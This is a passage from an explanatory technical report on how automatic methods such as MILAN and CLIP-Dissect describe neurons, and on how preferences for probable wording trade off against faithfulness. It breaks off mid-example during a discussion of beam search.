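# Plausibility constraints on automatically generated descriptions of neurons and other neural network components

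## Neurons, descriptions and what makes a description plausible

Automatic description methods generate short texts describing what activates a part of a neural network or what information that part holds. A plausibility constraint is anything in such a method that favours descriptions that are probable or natural as text, regardless of what the network does. Sometimes the constraint is an explicit term in a formula. Often it is an unintended effect of using a language model (a program that predicts the next word of a text) to write the descriptions.

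The smallest part of a network that these methods describe is the neuron, a unit that outputs one number, its activation, for each input or each position in an input. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presents a neuron in a scene-classification network that is active on patches of grass near animals but not on grass with no animals nearby. In a network that processes text, a neuron might be active on periods. OpenAI, which published descriptions of the neurons in its language model GPT-2 in 2023, used this example to show how much a description can leave open, because such a neuron could mark that the next word needs a capital letter or could count sentences.

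Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe, so researchers also study whole layers. A layer's activations at one position of an input form a list of numbers called the activation vector. A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors, roughly a weighted mix of neurons, that researchers treat as one meaningful unit. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a small number of directions. *Circuit Insights* (2025) recounts that researchers proposed sparse autoencoders because neurons mix concepts, and that later work found the resulting features easier to interpret than neurons.

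People used to work out what a neuron does by looking at its inputs one at a time. This is impractical for a large model, and even for GPT-2, which is small by present standards, OpenAI's release covers 307,200 neurons. Machines can do the work cheaply. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) puts the cost of describing and scoring 540 features at about $50, including $45 for scoring. The motive is partly safety, since a model's outputs may not reveal that it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company used written explanations of activations to audit two of its Claude models before release. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* used descriptions to find neurons in an image classifier that responded to misleading text in the pictures, and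 deleting those neurons made the classifier more robust.

Earlier automatic methods picked each label from a fixed list of concepts, so they could not describe a behaviour missing from that list. Free text removes that limit, but there are infinitely many possible strings and nearly all of them are gibberish, so a method needs some preference for readable ones to narrow the choice.

### From recorded activations to a description

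Most methods follow the same course. They run the network over a large collection of inputs, record the activations, and gather the exemplar set: the inputs, or parts of inputs, that activate a component most strongly. For a neuron *i*, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* defines it as

E_i = { x : f_i(x) > η_i }

where f_i(x) is the neuron's activation on input x and η_i is a threshold. In practice the exemplar set there held 15 images per neuron, with the threshold at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations and a mask on each image to show where the neuron was active. The team behind the GPT-2 descriptions, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did the same for text, and came across neurons for similes and one for breaks in a pattern. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*,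 they ran the model over 50,000 texts and used the top 20 for each neuron.

The strongest exemplars can mislead because a component may respond to something broader, or to something else, at lower activations. Newer pipelines sample a wider range of activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes up to ten top examples and adds five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws documents from every level of activation, including documents where the feature is inactive, and brackets the words on which it is active.

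Next, a language model reads the exemplars and generates one or more candidate descriptions, usually under a length limit (one sentence in the first of these pipelines, at most 20 words in the other). If there are several candidates, the pipeline selects one by score. If there is only one, the language model still chooses among possible descriptions as it generates each word. The pipeline in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* generates greedily, meaning the model picks the most probable next token (a word or a piece of a word) at every step.

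The last step is to test the description, preferably on inputs that were not used to write it. In Bills and colleagues' procedure, another language model predicts the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the score measures how closely the predictions track the real values. Most descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI found that a little over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

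### The probability of a text

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. To get the probability of a whole text, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in light of the tokens before it:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) calculate the probability of a sentence using a tiny model that predicts each word from only the one before it, trained on 9,332 questions about restaurants in Berkeley. The probability of "i want english food" is 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.000031, where the last factor is the probability that the sentence ends there. With "chinese" in place of "english", their figures give about 0.00019, six times as much. The two sentences are equally grammatical and either could be true of the speaker, but the second is more probable because more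 people in Berkeley had asked about Chinese food.

Such products quickly become tiny, so people usually work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. The natural logarithm of 0.000031 is −10.4. Each further token adds a number that is zero or negative, so the total falls as a text grows. Texts of different lengths can be compared by their perplexity, p^(−1/N), where p is the probability of the text and N is its number of tokens. The English food sentence has a perplexity of about 8, counting the stop as a fifth token, as if the model had to choose among eight equally likely tokens at each step.

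To illustrate the effect on descriptions with invented numbers, suppose the grass neuron responds only when the animals nearby have hooves, so "grass near ungulates" is the most accurate of the three labels below.

| Description | Token probabilities, with the stop last | Probability | Logarithm | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grass | 0.02 × 0.5 | 0.01 | −4.6 | 10 |
| grass near animals | 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.8 | 0.000016 | −11.0 | 16 |
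| grass near ungulates | 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.00002 × 0.8 | 0.000000016 | −18.0 | 89 |

The ranking by probability is the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy. Adding "near animals" makes the label 625 times less probable, and swapping in the rarer noun makes it another 1,000 times less probable. Perplexity shrinks the gap due to length but leaves most of the gap due to rarity. Real word frequencies vary just as widely. Jurafsky and Martin give "the" a probability of 0.06 in the text of their own book, "however" 0.0003 and "polyphonic" 0.0000018. One "polyphonic" therefore lowers a label's log probability nearly as much as five uses of "the", and an accurate label for a neuron that responds to polyphonic music can't avoid that penalty.

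Shorter texts are not always more probable, because which lengths are probable depends on the texts that the model learned from. If the model had learned only from full sentences, for example, it might assign a probability of 0.0001 to stopping after "grass", which would make "grass near animals" eight times more probable than "grass".

### Three senses of "plausible"

People call a description plausible when it is grammatical, names a familiar concept, or convinces a reader. These properties often occur together, which is probably why a single number seems able to represent all three.

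Grammar has the least to do with truth. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, split the probability of a string s into two influences, the message m behind it and whether the wording expresses that message correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all m and g

An ungrammatical sentence can thus get a higher probability than a correct one if its message is more probable. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English datasets and tested how well probability separates the two. No probability-based measure scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although averaging over length helped somewhat.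 The same models were right about 80% of the time when comparing two sentences that differed in little more than the error. Likelihood is therefore reasonably good for choosing between two wordings of the same claim. Rival descriptions of a neuron usually make different claims, so differences in how probable those claims are distort the comparison.

Likelihood tracks familiarity rather well. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models, each in two versions, on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The more typical event had the higher log probability in 91 to 93% of pairs. With pairs like "The nanny tutored the boy" and its reverse, where both events are possible, the figure fell to between 71 and 82%. Kauf and colleagues also warn that log probabilities vary with word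 frequency, length and how a model splits words into tokens.

Familiarity is decent evidence that a sentence about actors or nannies is true, because typical events happen more often. It is weaker evidence that a description of a neuron is true. A mild preference for familiar concepts is still defensible, because networks learn from pictures and texts that people made, and many neurons respond to things people have words for. But *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* also shows a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes. Its true description is grammatical and uses everyday words, yet names a category that nobody would have proposed. OpenAI allowed for even worse cases, in which a neuron represents a single concept that humans have no word for or do not understand at all.

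Whether a description is convincing depends on its readers. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) equates plausibility with persuasiveness and defines it as being convincing, whether or not the interpretation is faithful. The likelihood of a description's text reflects this only indirectly, through smooth wording and familiar content. Adding a specific detail may well make a description more persuasive, but it nearly always makes the text longer and less probable.

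The likelihood of a description depends on its grammar, familiarity, brevity and use of common words, and indirectly on its persuasiveness. None of these factors depends on the component under study. Likelihood also depends on how many ways there are to say the same thing. "Dog snouts" and "canine muzzles" compete for probability although they describe the same neuron equally well. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) identified this problem in how language models score answers, and proposed dividing out the probability that a wording has regardless of the question.

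### Plausibility against faithfulness

The standard distinction between plausibility and faithfulness comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An interpretation can have either without the other. Their example, which is close to the subject of this report, is a text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations that people wrote. Training pushes the generator towards plausible text but does not guarantee faithfulness. They consider an interpretation that is plausible but unfaithful possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and wrongly takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual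 reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human approval measures plausibility instead. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. Every interpretation simplifies the model and so fails on some input, which means a yes-or-no test would be of little use because it would label every interpretation unfaithful.

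They were writing about explanations of a model's decisions, but the distinction also applies to neurons, where faithfulness is easier to check. A model's reasoning process is hard to observe, whereas anyone with access to the network can record a neuron's activation on a new input and compare it with what the description implies. The label "grass" on the neuron from the beginning is partly faithful, because it is right about meadows with cows but wrong about empty lawns. It is also by far the most probable of the three labels under the invented figures above.

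A description that predicts activations well on ordinary text may still fail on unusual text because, as OpenAI concedes, it only describes a correlation. A description such as "active on periods" can also be accurate about a neuron's inputs without showing whether the neuron handles capital letters or counts sentences. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open problem to validate the faithfulness of language model explanations in general, because different tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions.

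A preference for plausible text can enter a description method in four places. The first is the score that ranks the candidates. MILAN, the method of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, scores a text by comparing its probability given the exemplars with its probability without them. The second is the pool of candidates, since the method can only choose a description that its search generates. The third is the explainer, a language model that writes a description from exemplars, together with its prompt, which may include instructions such as "one sentence". The fourth is a penalty during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, in which one model turns an activation vector into text and another turns the text back into a vector.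 Training penalizes the first model when its word probabilities drift from those of a reference model.

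## Scoring a description by fit and by the probability of its wording

MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons) was probably the first method to generate free-text descriptions of individual neurons, and researchers who propose newer methods still use it as a baseline. The formula in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* explicitly penalizes texts that are probable whatever the neuron does. This may be surprising, because rewarding such texts would give natural descriptions higher scores.

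### Two models of what people would write

MILAN describes a neuron using only its exemplar set E of 15 masked images, so the neuron's behaviour on other images does not affect the description. The score for a candidate description d uses both p(d | E), the probability that a person looking at the exemplars would write d, and p(d), the probability that a person would write d about any neuron at all. Neither is the probability that d is true of the neuron.

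To estimate them, the MILAN team needed examples of people describing neurons. Existing image captions were little use because they describe whole scenes in single images, so the team hired workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. It took about 20,000 units from seven networks, including image classifiers and image generators, and showed each unit's exemplar set to three workers. Each worker had to summarize in one sentence everything inside the highlighted regions, which might show one thing or several. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid eight cents.

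This produced 60,000 descriptions, averaging 4.5 words. The workers often disagreed. For example, three who saw the same exemplars wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes".

The model for p(d | E) is a captioner adapted from Show, Attend and Tell, a 2015 system that describes single images. A ready-made image classifier turns each of the 15 images into a list of numbers. The list draws on several layers of the classifier, so it covers colours and textures as well as whole objects. The mask weights the list towards the highlighted regions. A second network writes the description one word at a time. It reweights the 15 lists before each word and stops after at most 15 tokens.

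The model for p(d) is a two-layer LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word. The team trained it on the annotation text, without images, so it reflects how crowd workers write about highlighted patches rather than how people write in general. *MAMI* (Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues, 2024) lists the ten most frequent words in one part of the data, including "objects", "colored", "white", "lines" and "black". The phrase "white colored objects" is probably very ordinary in these annotations, though it would be odd in a newspaper.

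### Pointwise mutual information and its weighted form

MILAN's starting point is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the exemplars raise the probability of a description:

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

With natural logarithms, a text that becomes 20 times more probable once the exemplars are known scores about 3, and one whose probability stays the same scores 0. "Objects" may be a likely description of some neuron, but if it is just as likely for every other neuron, its PMI is 0.

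Picking the text with the highest PMI tends to give disfluent descriptions. Subtracting log p(d) raises the score of anything improbable, and a text can be improbable because it is specific or because it is badly written. The subtraction also discourages common function words such as "the". The MILAN team therefore weakened it with a weight, lambda:

wpmi(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The team set lambda to 0.2 in all its experiments. It considered only 50 candidate descriptions, which it found using the captioner alone, by beam search (a procedure that keeps extending the most probable partial texts).

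Bayes' rule shows how much of the preference for probable wording survives the subtraction. The rule relates the captioner's probability to the probability of the exemplars given the description:

log p(d | E) = log p(E | d) + log p(d) − log p(E)

Substituting this into the weighted score gives

wpmi(d) = log p(E | d) + (1 − λ) log p(d) − log p(E)

The first term is the fit, which is how probable these exemplars would be if d were the right description. The middle term is the prior, the probability of the wording before anyone has looked at the neuron, weighted by 1 − λ. The last term is the same for every description of a given neuron, so it doesn't affect the ranking. When λ is 0, the score is that of an ordinary captioner, and the prior has its full weight. MILAN sets λ to 0.2, which gives the prior four fifths of that weight. When λ is 1, the prior drops out and only the fit affects the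 ranking.

The subtracted language model term penalizes generic labels that would suit almost any neuron, but it does nothing to make descriptions natural. Natural wording comes mainly from the captioner, which learned from human sentences, so p(d | E) already includes a prior for such wording. Keeping lambda well below 1 preserves most of that prior, and the restricted search removes most garbled strings before scoring starts.

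The derivation from Bayes' rule is exact only if the LSTM's probability for each text equals the captioner's probability for that text averaged over all exemplar sets. The MILAN team trained the two models separately, with different designs and stopping rules, so the equality holds only roughly. The mismatch is likely to be worst for strange strings, since neither model was trained on anything like them. If the captioner gives such a string too high a probability, or the LSTM gives it too low a one, the string gets a high score for reasons unrelated to the neuron.

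### How lambda changes the winner

Suppose the neuron that responds to grass near animals has three candidate descriptions. The third is a jumble of words that nobody would write, but it happens to identify the exemplars very precisely. The log probabilities below are invented and replace the earlier ones for these labels.

| Candidate | log p(d) | log p(d given E) | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 |
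|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grass | −4 | −2 | **−2.0** | −1.2 | 2.0 |
| grass near animals | −9 | −2.6 | −2.6 | **−0.8** | 6.4 |
| a garbled but precise string | −16 | −9 | −9.0 | −5.8 | **7.0** |

An ordinary captioner would choose "grass" because it is slightly more probable given the exemplars. At a setting of 0.2, the accurate label scores highest, because "grass" is such a common description that its high probability is weak evidence about this neuron. At a setting of 1, the garbled string scores highest.

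The last column gives the fit, apart from a constant, so we can use it to find the values of lambda at which the top-scoring description changes. "Grass near animals" fits better than "grass" by 4.4, but its log prior is lower by 5. It scores higher when (1 − λ) × 5 is less than 4.4, which means lambda is above 0.12. The garbled string improves the fit by another 0.6 and lowers the log prior by another 7. It scores highest when (1 − λ) × 7 is less than 0.6, which means lambda is above about 0.91.

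Any lambda between those two values gives the same result here, but other labels may need a higher setting. In the earlier example, replacing "animals" with the more accurate "ungulates" made the label 1,000 times less probable. With the full prior, "ungulates" would have to make the exemplars 1,000 times more probable to score higher. At a lambda of 0.2, it would still have to make them about 250 times more probable (1,000 to the power 0.8). The weighting therefore helps most when the extra detail uses words that people often write about neurons.

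### Where the weight came from

The MILAN team took the weight from research on image captions. In *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) studied why captioning models write nearly the same sentence for very different pictures. They took the five most frequent captions in a training set, such as "a man holding a tennis racquet on a tennis court", and for each test image kept only those that mentioned an object missing from the picture. On 73% of the images, a strong captioner gave at least one of these false captions a higher probability than at least one human-written caption for that image.

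This test is fairly easy to fail, since one weak human caption is enough. But the captioner computed all of these probabilities with the image as input, and it still favored common wording over accuracy. Length doesn't explain this either, at least in the example that Wang and colleagues work through, where the correct caption "a boy shows off his arm cast on his skateboard" had a much lower average log probability per word than the tennis caption.

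Wang and colleagues' remedy has the same form as MILAN's score. The captioner proposes ten candidates, and the method selects the one with the highest weighted PMI. They chose lambda separately for each pairing of a captioner with a language model by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For one captioner paired with an LSTM, the best value was 0.2, the same as MILAN's, but the best values ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 across pairings, so 0.2 should not be assumed to be right in general. They judged each value by the average of six measures, five of which compare a caption with human ones, so the tuning partly favored captions that resemble human ones.

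They tested three captioners with three language models each. In all nine combinations, subtracting the language model improved a score for hallucinated objects (objects mentioned in the caption but absent from the image) and slightly lowered BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a caption shares with human captions. For the pairing with a lambda of 0.2, the hallucination score fell from 8.68 to 8.20, where lower is better, and BLEU fell from 23.03 to 22.79. Removing part of the prior thus made the captions slightly more accurate and slightly less like human ones.

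Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) had earlier used the formula in chatbots. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, they tried to stop a model from answering "I don't know" to almost everything, and they trace the use of mutual information as an objective back to speech recognition in the 1980s. They also got garbled text. They argue that, in theory, an ungrammatical reply should never be chosen while lambda is below 1, because the first term should penalize bad grammar more than the second rewards it. In practice, some ungrammatical replies escaped the penalty, as one would expect if the two models' probabilities don't quite match.

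Li and colleagues noticed that the ungrammatical parts tended to come late in a reply, especially in long replies. One of their fixes was to subtract the language model's log probability for only the first few words. MILAN avoids the problem by scoring only finished candidates to which the captioner assigns high probability.

Text may be fluent with much less weight on the prior than MILAN uses. *Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (2016) combines a speaker, which writes captions, with a listener, which judges how well a caption picks out its image. People rated 1,000 captions for fluency and accuracy. The captions were fluent but generic when the speaker had all the weight, and more accurate but less fluent when the listener did. Giving the speaker 2% of the weight raised the average fluency rating to 4.8, the same as for the speaker alone, without a substantial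 loss of accuracy.

A rearrangement from Li and colleagues puts MILAN's score in the same form, (1 − λ) log p(d | E) + λ log p(E | d) plus a constant. This gives the captioner, MILAN's counterpart to the speaker, 80% of the weight. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the models' log probabilities may be on different scales, but the large gap between them suggests that a higher λ might have made MILAN's labels more specific while keeping them readable.

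### Agreement with human annotators

To test MILAN on unfamiliar networks, the team left one network out of the training data, generated descriptions of its neurons and compared them with the human annotations. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which uses the language model BERT to turn the words of two texts into vectors and compares those vectors. The table gives the results for four networks and the agreement between the human annotators. ImageNet is a collection of images of objects, and Places365 is a collection of images of scenes.

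| Network and its training images | Captioner alone | MILAN | Annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .38 − .04 = .34 | .38 | .25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | .37 − .06 = .31 | .37 | .27 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | .35 − .08 = .27 | .35 | .21 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | .31 − .01 = .30 | .31 | .17 |

The captioner alone corresponds to a lambda of 0, so the gap between the first two columns is the effect of subtracting a fifth of the log prior. MILAN scores higher on all four networks, though only barely on the last. This is decent evidence that the subtraction brings labels closer to what people write about these exemplars. It is weaker evidence about the best value of lambda, because the comparison covers only two settings.

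In the last column, MILAN's descriptions match the annotators' descriptions more closely than those match one another. Part of this difference may come from the calculation, because a text compared with three human descriptions at once has three chances to match. But a typical description can also resemble each of several people's answers more than those answers resemble one another. For example, "long objects" would share something with each of the three descriptions of snakes and poles quoted earlier.

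MILAN's descriptions are plainer than human ones, averaging 2.7 words compared with 4.5. Its more than 50,000 descriptions use about 1,000 different words, while the human annotations use about 4,600. About 20% of MILAN's words are adjectives, roughly twice the human share.

The formula accounts for some of this brevity. If one ignores the token that ends the text, a further word w raises the score only when

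p(w | E, earlier words) > p(w | earlier words)^λ

Suppose the language model gives the next word a probability of 0.01. At a lambda of 1, adding the word raises the score if the captioner gives it a probability above 0.01. At a lambda of 0.2, the captioner's probability must be above 0.40. Even for a rarer word, to which the language model gives a probability of 0.0001, it must be above 0.16. A captioner is rarely that sure of a specific detail, so stopping early often gives the better score. The small vocabulary probably has more to do with the captioner, since captioning models overuse common words even when their training data contain many rarer ones.

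These tendencies matter when people draw conclusions from the wording. The MILAN team counted the adjectives in its descriptions of neurons in ResNet18, an image classifier, and deleted the neurons with the most adjectives first. The classifier's accuracy fell faster than when the team deleted neurons at random. The drop in accuracy is a fact about the network, but the order of deletion depended partly on MILAN's bias toward words like "colored".

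The method's failures also show the limits of each part of the score. For a neuron whose exemplars included brass instruments, and which a person described as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", MILAN produced "noodle dishes". Subtracting the prior doesn't prevent this label because it is short, fluent and specific. For exemplars that a person called "sea life", MILAN produced "similar color patterns", which is so vague that one would expect the subtraction to prevent it. The captioner apparently produced no better candidate, since the team attributes such labels to concepts missing from the training data.

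Some outputs don't even read naturally. One description reads "Sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on" and breaks off at the length limit. Fauzulhaq and colleagues show another neuron, which MILAN labelled "Roofs and roofs", whose exemplars included the tops of buildings, windows, furniture and the middle of a pizza. A captioner can give repeated phrases a high probability, and the rest of the method can do little to correct that.

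### Why human-like wording is no test of faithfulness

A high BERTScore means that a description resembles what a person wrote about 15 pictures, so the score measures plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object in *CoSy* that this comparison tests how well the description matches the most activating images, not how accurately it describes the neuron. If a neuron responds to something broader at lower activations, annotators and MILAN could agree perfectly and both miss most of what it does.

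MILAN also has an advantage in this comparison because its captioner learned from workers on the same task, so it picked up their phrasing along with their judgements. The two older methods in the comparison choose from fixed lists of concepts, and they scored between .01 and .25. Part of MILAN's lead over them must come from matching the annotators' phrasing. Comparing MILAN with its captioner alone is fairer, because both versions learned from the same annotations.

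Descriptions can also contradict each other despite similar wording. For one neuron, the human description was "horizontal lines" and MILAN's was "diagonal lines". These share a word and their other words are closely related, so a measure based on word similarity should rate them as close, even though they can't both be accurate.

The annotations may be too noisy for this use. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) gave every neuron the same label, "depictions". This label agreed with the human annotations better than any tested method's descriptions did, although it gives no information about any neuron. They suspect that annotators disagree so much that a generic label, which slightly matches every annotation, scores better than a specific description, which tends to match none. They conclude that the annotations are unreliable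 as a ground truth for comparing methods.

Wang and colleagues had found a similar weakness in SPICE, a measure that compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in the image. A program that recognized only ten kinds of object, such as "person", "tree" and "wall", scored 0.11, while a captioner trained to write distinctive captions scored 0.10. Such a benchmark can favour generic text even if the method's formula discourages it.

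*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* calls the comparison with human annotations a sanity check of the trained models, not direct evidence of MILAN's usefulness or reliability. Later work has still aimed for higher scores on it. Fauzulhaq and colleagues gave MILAN's captioner a more elaborate way of weighing the images, and report that BERTScore rose from .473 to .481 and BLEU from 14.6 to 17.7 on their combined data. These gains show that the new captioner imitates annotators better, but they don't establish whether its labels are more accurate.

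Tests on the neurons themselves are less favourable to MILAN. Kopf and colleagues used a text-to-image model to generate pictures from each description. Their main score is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than an ordinary photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. Correct labels for output neurons, whose function is known, scored 0.98 or more. MILAN's descriptions averaged between 0.44 and 0.65 across six networks, with 50 neurons tested in each.

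These low scores may overstate the problem, because MILAN often produces labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which a text-to-image model has trouble drawing even if they are true of the neuron. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge this but add that a description ought to be understandable. Vagueness is a defect even in a true label, because a label that nobody can turn into an example is hard to check by any method.

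Other evaluations, by researchers proposing rival methods, are mixed. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) describes MILAN's labels as sometimes very accurate but often too generic or even semantically incorrect. In a crowdsourced comparison by Bai and colleagues, MILAN's labels averaged 3.2 and 3.1 out of 5 on two networks, and raters preferred them to three alternatives about 13% of the time. The raters saw only each neuron's ten most activating images, so their judgments have the same limitation as the original annotations.

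The best evidence in MILAN's favour comes from deleting neurons that responded to misleading text. The team trained a classifier on images, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner, then tested it on images with random class names. Its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 points, whereas applying the same procedure to all units raised it by less than one point. The descriptions must therefore have been right often enough to locate neurons that affected accuracy, at least for a concept as common and concrete as written text.

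MILAN's poor results probably come more from its captioner and the texts it proposes than from the weighted score. CLIP-Dissect uses a similar score, a softened version of weighted PMI, but it chooses labels from a ready-made list of concepts and uses a different model of how text relates to images. It did much better in the tests by Kopf and colleagues, reaching between 0.78 and 0.95 on the same six networks, though some of the difference is because its short, concrete labels are easier to draw.

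## How the search decides which descriptions can be found

A low prior makes a description less likely to be chosen, but a description that isn't among the candidates can't be chosen at all. Methods for image networks have taken their candidates from lists of concepts, logical formulas, captioning models and summaries by language models. Each of these sources leaves out some true descriptions.

### Lists of concepts

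Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, was the first method to label individual neurons automatically. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that show each concept on a fixed list. As *CLIP-Dissect* explains, the method finds the pixels where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with each concept's pixels, using intersection over union (IoU):

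IoU = (pixels in both sets) / (pixels in at least one set)

If a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels and a concept covers 2,000, an overlap of 500 pixels gives an intersection over union (IoU) of 500 / 2,500 = 0.2. The neuron gets the best-matching concept as its label if that concept's IoU is above 0.04.

Network Dissection uses no language model, but its labels always read naturally because people wrote the list of concepts it chooses from. It can't output a concept that nobody has marked in the images, or any combination of concepts. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes a neuron in a scene classifier that responds to sports fields other than football fields. Network Dissection labels it "bullring", which sounds like a precise finding but is only the closest match on the list, with an IoU of 0.05.

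CLIP-Dissect doesn't need marked pixels. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors that are similar when an image and a text match. Users can therefore supply any list of texts, and the method scores every entry. The default list is the 20,000 most common English words. Because it contains only single words, the method can't use it to produce "grass near animals" or "sea lion", the correct label for one of the neurons that the CLIP-Dissect team tested.

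The score is a softened version of weighted PMI. The ordinary version multiplies the probabilities that CLIP gives a word for each exemplar, so one image that doesn't match can ruin an otherwise good label. CLIP-Dissect instead gives each of the neuron's top 100 images a probability q of belonging in the exemplar set, falling from 0.998 for the strongest to 0.97 for the hundredth. For a word t and an image x, it multiplies the terms

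1 + q(x) × (p(t | x) − 1)

If the word doesn't match an image at all, p(t | x) is 0, and the term is 0.002 for the strongest image and 0.03 for the hundredth. A mismatch still lowers the word's score considerably, but better matches on other images can make up for it.

The method then subtracts the logarithm of p(t), which it estimates by averaging how well the word fits the exemplar sets of all the neurons in the layer. A word therefore scores lower if it fits many neurons, regardless of how common it is in ordinary text. CLIP-Dissect subtracts this term at full weight, while MILAN subtracts only a fifth of its log prior. Full weight is probably safe here because a list of English words contains no garbled strings that could score highest.

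CLIP-Dissect measured how much the list matters using the output neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The correct label for each of these neurons is the name of its class. The table shows how similar the method's labels were to the class names, measured with two text encoders. A score of 1 means identical.

| List of candidates | Similarity (CLIP) | Similarity (MPNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts | 0.74 | 0.42 |
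| 3,000 words | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 words | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| 20,000 words | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| ImageNet class names | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The neurons, images and scoring formula are the same in every row, so the differences between rows come from the list. Lengthening the list of common words helps a little. Using a list that contains the right answers nearly solves the problem, but nobody has such a list for neurons inside a network.

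### Formulas built from concepts

Mu and Andreas expanded Network Dissection's pool by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their best formula for the sports-field neuron includes "pitch", "volleyball court", "baseball stadium" and "tennis court", and excludes "football field". The IoU rises from 0.05 to 0.12 with three concepts and to 0.17 with ten.

Researchers choose the maximum length of a formula. Mu and Andreas set it to ten concepts for most of their image analysis, while the MILAN team set it to three when running the method as a baseline. Across the neurons of one layer, raising the limit from one concept to ten increased the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Some increase was inevitable because a higher limit still allows every shorter formula, but a gain of 68% suggests that single concepts had missed a lot of what these neurons respond to.

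The formulas fit better than single labels, but they read less naturally. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a neuron that detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Mu and Andreas examined 128 neurons by hand and judged that 28 had formulas like this one, whose concepts share a visual pattern but aren't obviously related in meaning. A person still has to look at the images and come up with the words "vertical rails".

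Some simple descriptions can't be written as formulas. "Grass AND cow" requires both labels on the same pixel, but a patch of grass beside a cow is labelled only as grass, so the formula can't describe a neuron that responds to grass near animals. The closest available formula might combine "grass" with a label for the whole scene, such as a pasture. Mu and Andreas left spatial relations such as "above" and "below" to future work.

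The number of possible formulas also makes it impractical to score them all. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, count the formulas with exactly k different concepts as

cᵏ⁻¹ × N × (N − 1) × … × (N − k + 1)

where N is the number of concepts and c the number of ways to connect them. Mu and Andreas had 1,105 concepts and, in effect, three connectives (AND, OR and AND NOT). For three concepts, this gives 9 × 1,105 × 1,104 × 1,103, or about 12 billion formulas, although many of them are equivalent.

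Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search. They started with single concepts, kept the ten with the highest IoU, extended each with every other concept, and again kept the best ten. By this count, the search scores about 67,000 formulas to reach a length of three concepts. It can't build a formula such as (A AND B) OR (C AND D), because it adds one concept at a time to the end of an existing formula.

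### What MILAN's beam search discards

Beam search favours natural wording only if the score that ranks partial candidates favours it. Mu and Andreas rank formulas by IoU, which measures fit. MILAN ranks partial texts by the probability its captioner gives them, so the search can discard a description early because it starts with an unusual word.

Suppose a captioner is describing the neuron for grass near animals, and the search keeps two partial texts at each step. The tree below uses invented probabilities. It shows each word's probability given the word before it, and the last number is the probability of both words together.

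```
start
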